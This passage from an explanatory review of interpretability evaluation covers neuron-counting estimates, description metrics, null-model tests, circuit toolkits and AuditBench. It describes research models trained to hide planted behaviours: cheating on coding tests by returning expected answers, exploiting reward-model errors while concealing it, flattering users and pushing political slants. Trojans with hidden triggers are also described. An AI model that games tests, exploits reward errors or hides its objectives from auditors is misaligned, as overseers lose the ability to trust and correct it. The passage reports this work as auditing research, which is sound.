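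The same study gave GPT-4's descriptions and excerpts to a different simulator, Jev, whose correlation was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was slightly ahead on rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, at 0.083 against 0.074. Any count of neurons above a threshold could therefore change with the simulator or the type of correlation, even if the descriptions stayed the same.

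### The 2026 estimates

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also have minor side uses. Around 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

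Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged about 70% to have just one main meaning.

| | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit counted | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Preliminary audits |
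| Explainer | GPT-4, from five excerpts | Cammarata with current AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues with current AI tools |
| Criterion | Correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Judge | Automatic comparison with GPT-4's predictions | Cammarata with AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues with AI tools |

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In Qwen's design, an activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output direction to the model's internal signals, and a negative one subtracts it.

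Counting poles instead of neurons can make a model look more understandable. If 100 neurons each respond to cooking when positive and to contract law when negative, all 200 poles respond to one thing, but none of the neurons does. Even if each pole independently had a 90% chance of responding to one thing, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles, and some of those neurons would still respond to two unrelated things. The gap between 70% and 90% therefore doesn't measure how much more understandable Qwen is than GPT-2 XL.

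The two GPT-2 XL figures allow a better comparison because the model is the same, so newer architecture or larger size can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Sampling error can't explain it either, since the 95% margin of error for 70% of 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points. The remaining differences are the explainer, the criterion and the judge, which all changed together. Someone could separate their effects by running the 2023 simulation test on the new descriptions of those 500 neurons, since OpenAI released its activations and scores. The rise would be due to better explanations if the new descriptions scored well, and to the looser criterion if they scored as badly as the old ones.

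Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay a meaningful contribution but also said that its most-quoted numbers, 1.7% and 90%, are not comparable.

Cammarata has stronger evidence that architecture matters, but it comes from vision models. Researchers first studying the image classifier InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret with later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data. Retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, so better tools alone don't explain the change.

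### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but objected that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thought several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

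In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the later responses as extensions of one function. A stricter judge could count the spelling pattern and the phrase about home repairs as two functions. The two judges would then report different percentages of understandable neurons, even though they agree on what activates this one.

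The essay partly anticipates the objection. Cammarata writes in a footnote that the share of single-job neurons depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one considers. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Cammarata doesn't think the exact number matters much and thinks it is more important to ask why several things share a neuron. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata goes further and calls monosemanticity (having one meaning) "almost the wrong question".

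This is a reasonable research position, but it weakens the 90% figure, which can't be compared with another group's result if it depends on a choice that nobody has fixed. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks each neuron's behaviour into simple conditions and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. In one version of the method, neurons in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B had about five clusters each. A different rule for merging clusters could give fewer, and Cammarata might well regard several of the five as variations on one function.

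The looser definition has merit because some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things are responding to something those things share. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained "pr" words. In InceptionV1, a neuron known for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to pointed shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases test the new description on images that weren't used to come up with it.

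Without such tests, a clever enough judge can find a common theme in almost anything. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces them all. If the neuron ignored Italian shoes, cheese and furniture, "made in Italy" would summarize its activations neatly but predict them poorly.

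### Broad descriptions, recall and precision

Recall is the share of the neuron's activations that a description covers. Precision is the share of the texts matching the description on which the neuron is active. Suppose the imaginary neuron is active on 20 of 1,000 texts, and five of those 20 are about red sports cars. One hundred of the 1,000 texts mention something made in Italy, including all 20 on which the neuron is active.

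| | "Made in Italy" | "Red sports cars" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts matching the description | 100 | 5 |
| Of these, texts that activate the neuron | 20 | 5 |
| Recall | 100% | 25% |
| Precision | 20% | 100% |
| F1 score | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Correlation | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on half active, half random inactive texts | 96% | 63% |

The broad description is wrong about four of every five texts it matches, yet it scores much higher than the narrow one in the last row. Only 80 of the 980 inactive texts mention anything Italian, so a random sample of inactive texts rarely exposes the mistake. The narrow description scores higher on both correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall.

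The last row resembles a popular test called detection. Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used it together with a related test, fuzzing, to score descriptions of SAE features:

- In detection, a language-model judge reads the description and several texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. SAEBench's automated-interpretation metric works this way.
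- In fuzzing, the texts have some words marked. The judge decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

Fuzzing can catch a mistake that detection misses. If a feature responds only to the word "bank", the description "texts about finance" may do well at detection, but in fuzzing, a judge relying on that description has no reason to reject a text with "loan" marked.

Both tests are far cheaper than simulation because the judge makes one decision per text instead of predicting a number for every token. EleutherAI, the research group behind them, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The group acknowledges that these scores favour recall and that random counterexamples test precision only weakly. Harder counterexamples,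 such as texts about Italian cheese, would test it better.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into two general sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). One check removes many of the correct labels that mark where a concept is present, and the other adds many wrong ones. A good metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Many commonly used metrics failed because their scores hardly changed.

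The 1,000 texts show how this happens. A perfect description matches exactly the 20 active texts. Now damage it in each of the two ways:

| | Perfect | Half the correct matches removed | 20 wrong matches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 texts | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Of these four metrics, only F1 detects both wrong and missing matches. Recall doesn't detect the wrong ones, precision doesn't detect the missing ones, and accuracy barely changes in either case because the neuron is inactive on 98% of texts. Passing the checks is a minimum requirement and doesn't make a metric suitable for every purpose. For example, someone who wants to find every text that might activate a dangerous feature could reasonably care most about recall.

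### Counting functions instead of meanings

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay changes the definition again. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% figure. They traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

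Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, mainly handles Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their result supports the essay's general claim but doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because they studied a different model and counted something different.

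They also tested their descriptions by having a judge predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random texts. The "made in Italy" description reached 96% in a similar imaginary test despite a precision of only 20%, so this result alone can't rule out descriptions that are too broad. In a more demanding test, the judge simulated strong activations token by token, and putting these values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. In another, the judge wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to.

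Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output each time. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons each add only one concept, because a neuron could add unrelated concepts in different contexts without ever adding them together.

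All these counts give most weight to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by showing that ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of data determines how hard a model is to interpret. People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an average over ordinary text may include few such situations.

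The 2.9% result also came from one model. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. This increase is relevant to another of Nanda's worries, that researchers may understand part of what each neuron does without having a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but have a different role in combination with others, and larger models use many more neurons at once.

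## AuditBench: comparing tools by whether they uncover planted behaviours

The share of understandable neurons depended on who judged the descriptions and how strictly. Tools can also be evaluated by what someone achieves with them. AuditBench, a benchmark from March 2026, tests how well an AI agent can identify hidden behaviours planted in models, either with an extra tool or by conversation alone. The agent identified the behaviour in about 37% of attempts by conversation alone and in more than 50% with the best tools, which relied on prompts rather than the model's internals. Interpretability tools gave mixed results and helped mainly on the easier models.

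### From planted flaws to an auditing game

A researcher who plants a flaw in a model knows what an investigator should find. This gives ground truth only about the model's behaviour, whereas the small network in MIB also has a known internal mechanism.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a learned rule that gives a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any picture "bullfrog". Others were textures spread over the whole image. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier label a photograph "cicada".

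The first test gave 16 attribution methods an easy version of the task, in which the image already contained the trigger and the method only had to mark it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector.

A real investigator would not have an image containing the trigger, because the trigger is what they are trying to find. Feature synthesis tools instead generate images from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven of these tools by measuring how much their images helped people identify the trigger. The tools achieved more than the attribution methods while using less information, but they still needed much improvement.

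The trojans also differed in strength. The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images, while the ordinary objects worked on only 31% to 43%. A tool that reveals the emoji patch but not the fork may be better suited to patches, or it may find only strong trojans.

Anthropic applied the idea to language models in 2025 with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their techniques included SAEs.

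This showed that an audit can succeed, but testing a tool on one model isn't enough to establish that it works in general. The tool may happen to suit that behaviour, or the way the researchers trained it into the model. The same investigators also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so a fair comparison of ten tools would need ten separate groups of investigators.

### How AuditBench works

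*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

AuditBench plants each behaviour in two ways, by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. It then trains the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in all. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

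An investigation has four steps:

1. The agent, itself a language model, talks to the target model and calls any extra tool it has.
2. It keeps a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviours.
3. At the end it submits up to ten guesses.
4. Another language model judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool configurations, including conversation alone. Black-box tools use only the target model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or change its activations.

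| Group | Tools | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prefilling | Answers whose opening words the agent has written |
| | User sampling | Messages that the target model writes in the user's place |
| | Text completion | Continuations of plain text, with no chat format |
| | Petri | Results of a separate automated audit |
| Scaffolded black-box | Automated versions of the first three | Answers to many varied prompts that a helper model has written |
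| White-box | Two kinds of steering | Steered and normal answers side by side |
| | SAE | Descriptions of the most active features |
| | Logit lens | Words that the activations at a middle layer already favour |
| | Activation oracle | Written descriptions of activations |

AuditBench ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration. This averages out much of the luck in a single investigation, but the results still cover only 14 behaviours, and a tool's average could be different on another 14 behaviours.

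### What the agent found

Conversation was enough to uncover behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but it often failed for those that appear only in particular contexts, because the agent never saw them. Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion did best overall, each with a success rate above 50%.

Activation oracles were the best white-box tool, helping more than SAEs and the logit lens. On models with document training and weaker concealment, they beat conversation alone for eight of the 14 behaviours. The most striking gain was on a model that argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 88% of its attempts with the oracle and in none without it.

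The researchers also found a fault in the training data for the stronger concealment method, which had led some models to add imaginary user replies to their own answers. They retrained these models and reran all the experiments. In the rerun, conversation alone uncovered the regulation behaviour in one of 16 attempts, SAEs in eight and activation oracles in 14. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each uncovered it in 15, so the oracles' large gain over conversation does not show that an auditor had to look inside the model.

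No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling uncovered that behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the document version with weaker concealment and in 14 on the conversation version. When the target model had to write the user's messages, it produced lines such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety", and the agent then checked how the model treated people who work there. Activation oracles did extremely well on the regulation model but were no help on this one, so a benchmark with only one of the two models would have given a misleading picture of them.

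The training method mattered as much as the tool. In the rerun, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models with document training and weaker concealment, and 22.2% for models with conversation training and stronger concealment. On the harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

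Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an agent, by running it on the target model and asking a language-model judge whether the output contained information that would identify the behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

One problem is that agents underused the tools, often calling one only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. In the rerun, agents with plain text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of their investigations. These agents succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

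Noise is another cause. A model steered towards honesty may report faults it doesn't have, and the agent then wastes time investigating them. On the models with document training and weaker concealment, honesty steering lowered the agent's success rate by 11 points compared with conversation alone.

The third cause is that agents often fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool gave agents a relevant clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The judge in the standalone test has an easier task because it is given the behaviour and only has to recognise evidence for it.

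### What the success rate combines

An AuditBench success rate depends on the tool, the agent using it, the instructions and format that connect them, and the judge. Plain and scaffolded text completion give the same access to the target model, so the difference between their scores comes from how they provide that access.

The packaging put several white-box tools at a disadvantage. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned results only for 50 fixed prompts, not for prompts the agent wrote. The agent could give a scaffolded black-box tool a hint about what to look for and receive answers to up to 100 new prompts. An agent that suspected a bias about regulation could therefore direct the black-box search towards it, but could not ask to see which SAE features were active during a conversation about regulation.

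The agent in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger agent might call the tools more often and interpret them better, which could change the tools' ranking as well as their scores. The researchers expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

The scoring rule does not penalise false alarms, so an agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as an agent that makes only the correct guess. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour. In a real audit, nine false alarms would be a serious problem, and the model might have nothing to find. The rule can also be too harsh, since an agent gets no credit for reporting a real oddity of the original Llama model.

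One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the concealment training had targeted questioning through text, which should have put black-box tools at a disadvantage. White-box tools still did not do better. The commenter considered this meaningful evidence against using them for auditing, and thought the researchers had underplayed how surprising it was. Another commenter agreed about today's methods but thought that much better white-box methods might exist, since researchers had explored only a small part of the possibilities.

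The second commenter's distinction is reasonable, and the fixed prompts are another reason to limit the conclusion to the tools as AuditBench packaged them. Sheshadri and colleagues defend testing with an agent as closer to real use than scoring a tool's output alone. They also had to filter the raw SAE and oracle outputs in several stages because these were too long and noisy for the agent, and they expect further work on the tools to improve the results.

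### Later methods tested on the same models

AuditBench has made some direct comparisons of tools possible. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. They used hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours as training examples. With the standard AuditBench agent, the adapter had a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool.

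The gap between tool and agent appeared here too. The adapter produced a correct description at least once, a lenient standard, for 50 of the 56 models (89%). It had trouble with a public copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but never their underlying objective of getting high scores from reward models.

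*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from 2026, takes the difference in weights between the target and the model it came from, and keeps only the strongest direction in it, in the hope of isolating the planted behaviour. This method greatly improved on earlier ones for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for those trained on conversations, a gap that an average over both kinds of model would hide.

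Other work uses AuditBench's models but not its evaluation protocol. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random part of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. They tested this on seven smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using examples related to each planted behaviour but not matching it. All seven learned faster than the original Qwen model, most clearly when the researchers updated 10% to 20% of the trainable weights.

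That result can't be ranked against the adapter's 59% because the AuditBench agent has to work out what the behaviour is, whereas Kane and colleagues start with a suspicion and test it. They acknowledge that they did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

AuditBench concedes that its models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Training on one narrow behaviour can change a small, readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. It recommends testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind best resembles future AI systems.

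In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters in model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to show a particular behaviour. They planted three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models for each habit showed it about equally often.

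Activation oracles still gave very different results depending on how the model was trained. They led an investigator to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers had trained directly, but only 10.8% of the time in the subset where the researchers had mixed the examples into the model's ordinary training on human preferences. The average was 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating another planted model's answers. The training method that made a habit easiest to find also changed with the habit and the base model, so there is no simple way to correct for training method.

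Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not equalise the strength of the behaviour across its training methods. Part of the difference between its 51.3% and 22.2% success rates may therefore come from how strongly the models express the behaviour, as with the emoji and fork trojans. Their evidence is limited to very small models.

Planting a behaviour may also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 of the models with planted habits and found that the logit lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Results were mixed in a new set of medical models with planted biases. More of the bias showed in race-bias models with better medical accuracy, but less showed in gender-bias models with better chat quality. These are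 correlations, so they don't establish that the damage changed the tools' results.

Wang, Bau and Wallace list AuditBench among the collections whose builders reported only how often the planted behaviour appears. But the AuditBench researchers also checked three of their retrained models for wider damage. The three models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

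Experiments with introspection adapters give more direct evidence that recently planted behaviours are easier to detect. Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours either before or after training the adapter. The model reported them in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were planted after the training, compared with 8% and 10% when they were planted before it. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that other auditing tools did not help with behaviours that nobody had planted.

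Limited-parameter finetuning has at least worked on some natural behaviours. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating 5% of the trainable weights. Its score for fabricated code runs reached 64% of its score with full finetuning, and its scores for the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

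### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, opened in July 2026, that tests tools on weaknesses nobody planted. It uses AI systems entered in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest in solving difficult mathematical problems. These systems may reach a correct answer through sound reasoning or through a shortcut that fails when the problem changes slightly, and participants in the challenge are asked to predict which.

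Each test case consists of a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change. The change might be renaming the variables, adding an irrelevant detail, introducing typos, or removing a fact so that the problem has no solution. The entrant's program must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. Mathematicians have written each solution as a short program, which lets the organisers generate new versions and run the model on them to check whether it fails on most.

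Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 10% when the organisers made the problem unsolvable, so the model counts as not robust there. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on a reworded geometry problem, but it would still count as robust if it solved most of the reworded versions. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases.

Entries run on the organisers' computers without internet access and are scored by the share of correct predictions on a private test set. One track allows models of any size, and another only models below 10 billion parameters, for methods such as SAEs that take a lot of compute to train. The challenge's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes a slightly different task, in which entrants pick the robust model from a pair, but guessing gives 50% on either version.

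The organisers tested two simple methods on a sample of the data. A probe on the model's activations scored 58% (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasons scored 69% (±10 points). The task therefore seems possible but hard. The competition's workshop is on December 11, 2026, and no final ranking was available in early December.

Small leads in that ranking will mean little, because the plan is for 30 private problems and at least eight models, or about 240 test cases. Even if these were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, and the true margin is wider because many cases share a problem or a model. Entrants may also use word probabilities and other black-box statistics, so a program could win by predicting failures well without explaining how the model reasons. The ranking will therefore measure the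 value of interpretability only if the organisers compare entries that use the model's internals with entries that don't.

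## Proposals for common standards and the objections to them

Each benchmark described so far covers one family of methods or one kind of task, but other proposals would apply to the whole field. Some researchers want every paper to test its method on networks that contain nothing to find. Others want shared software and fuller reporting, claims that an experiment could refute, or proof that a method helps with a practical task. These proposals partly conflict, and critics can object that common tests may push a young field in the wrong direction.

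### Testing against networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately, so some passed by chance. If 10,000 volumes have no real response and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass. Researchers normally correct for this with a stricter threshold, but this analysis did not use one.

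*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test had already shown this for some saliency maps. The paper proposes a general version of that test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit.
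2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the observed score.
3. Build B null models, for example copies of the network with random weights, and apply the same method to each.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a researcher runs 99 null models and two of them score at least as high as the trained network. Then p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the trained network were no different from the null models, a p this low would occur at most 3% of the time. The formula counts the trained network as one more run, so p can never be zero. The test is valid for any number of null models, but a small number limits how low p can go. With 20, the lowest possible p is 1/21, about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

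The paper applied the test to probes that use the activations of BERT, an early language model, to separate positive from negative film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

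Other null models answer narrower questions:

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Random layers, but trained word representations | Do the layers add anything to what the words already carry? |
| Random weights in one block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Shuffled labels | Does the result depend on a real link between activations and labels? |

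The second of these null models gave a more favourable result for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on their names. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The model's layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

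SAEs face the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still found features that looked interpretable. An interpretable-looking feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept, since the feature may simply reflect the text, although this doesn't make the features of a trained model meaningless. Chanin used a different kind of null model, randomising the SAE and leaving the language model unchanged.

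Such controls predate SAEs. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed judging probes against control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but can also learn arbitrary labels for the same words with 85% accuracy, most of its success may come from memorising words. Only the 10-percentage-point difference counts in its favour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is a response to researchers who may think that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. Statistical checks also take little compute for methods that study a finished network. Shuffling labels or rotating the activations at one layer requires no retraining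 and often only a single run of the model.

A comparison with a null model can still mislead if the null model shares the property under study. Yona and Greenfeld raised this objection to the saliency test, where a correct map could mark the same digit for both a trained and a random network. A paper therefore has to state which null model it used and why that model contains nothing relevant.

### What a null test leaves open

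*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether features that beat null models have the effects their labels suggest. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next word most over-represented when the feature was active. If "London" is the next word in 1% of all positions but 6% of positions where a feature is active, the enrichment is 6. Features passed if their enrichment was above 4.

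This rule rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The researchers then removed each of the 600 most enriched features from the model's activations, one at a time. Removing a feature labelled "London" should make "London" harder to predict and affect other words less. Of the 405 features with enough data and suitable controls, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but had other labels.

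The real features passed far more often than the controls, so enrichment is informative. But more than half of the features that had passed a null test that seemed perfect lacked support for their labels. Some may have failed because the ablation test was too insensitive. The researchers checked the test with directions that should affect a chosen word. In the smaller model, it detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the enriched features passed it. The check didn't work in the larger model. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect.

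The null features were also easy to reject. Even the most realistic ones, noisy copies of real features, had lost most of the original enrichment. A researcher can pass a null test by choosing weak nulls, just as a method can look good against a weak baseline.

In a second experiment, the usual score had the opposite fault and accepted null mappings. The researchers fitted a mapping between the activations of two networks and accepted it if it reconstructed one set of activations well or if a common similarity score was high. That similarity score compares the two sets of activations and does not depend on the mapping. The rule accepted 12 of 20 null mappings between language models, including randomly rotated ones. A stricter test changed the activations of one network, used the mapping to transfer the change to the other, and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected every null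 mapping and accepted the four real ones.

### When several explanations fit equally well

A method can beat every null model and still return only one of several equally good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network whose input is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

Ablating either A or B to zero leaves the output correct, because the other still carries the input. So "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all get a perfect faithfulness score. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, which more data can't break.

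A different experiment can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to be 1, the full network outputs 1. The circuit with both components predicts this output, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 and is ruled out. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

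The paper therefore proposes that, before making a claim, researchers state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is and, if several explanations fit, report all of them. Researchers could still choose a question that favours their own method, but readers would be able to see that choice.

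### Shared software and fuller reporting

CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, tries to make circuit studies comparable through common code. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It contains 13 algorithms for finding circuits, which all save their results in the same format. Researchers can then run six diagnostics on any of them:

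- Causal patching gives everything outside the circuit its values from a counterfactual input.
- Ablation replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages.
- Stability measures whether new samples of data lead to the same circuit.
- Robustness measures whether the score survives changes such as paraphrasing.
- Baseline comparison sets the circuit against random circuits of equal size.
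- Generalisation tests the circuit on a related task.

CircuitKIT reports these separately because they often conflict. The table shows the six best-tested algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a different path between inputs, IBCircuit learns which components to keep, and CD-T tracks how much each component contributes as the signal moves forward. The ablation replaces activations with zeros. The last column gives the share of 15 attention heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit that appear among an algorithm's top 15 components.

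| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

EAP-GP found the most known heads and tied for the top patching score, but came fifth on ablation. CD-T had the best ablation score but found none of the known heads. Seth and colleagues take this disagreement as the main argument for reporting several metrics. The comparison with known heads is somewhat unfair to CD-T because 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their circuit, so it could have found at most three of the heads. ACDC did badly partly because the study forced its circuits to a fixed size.

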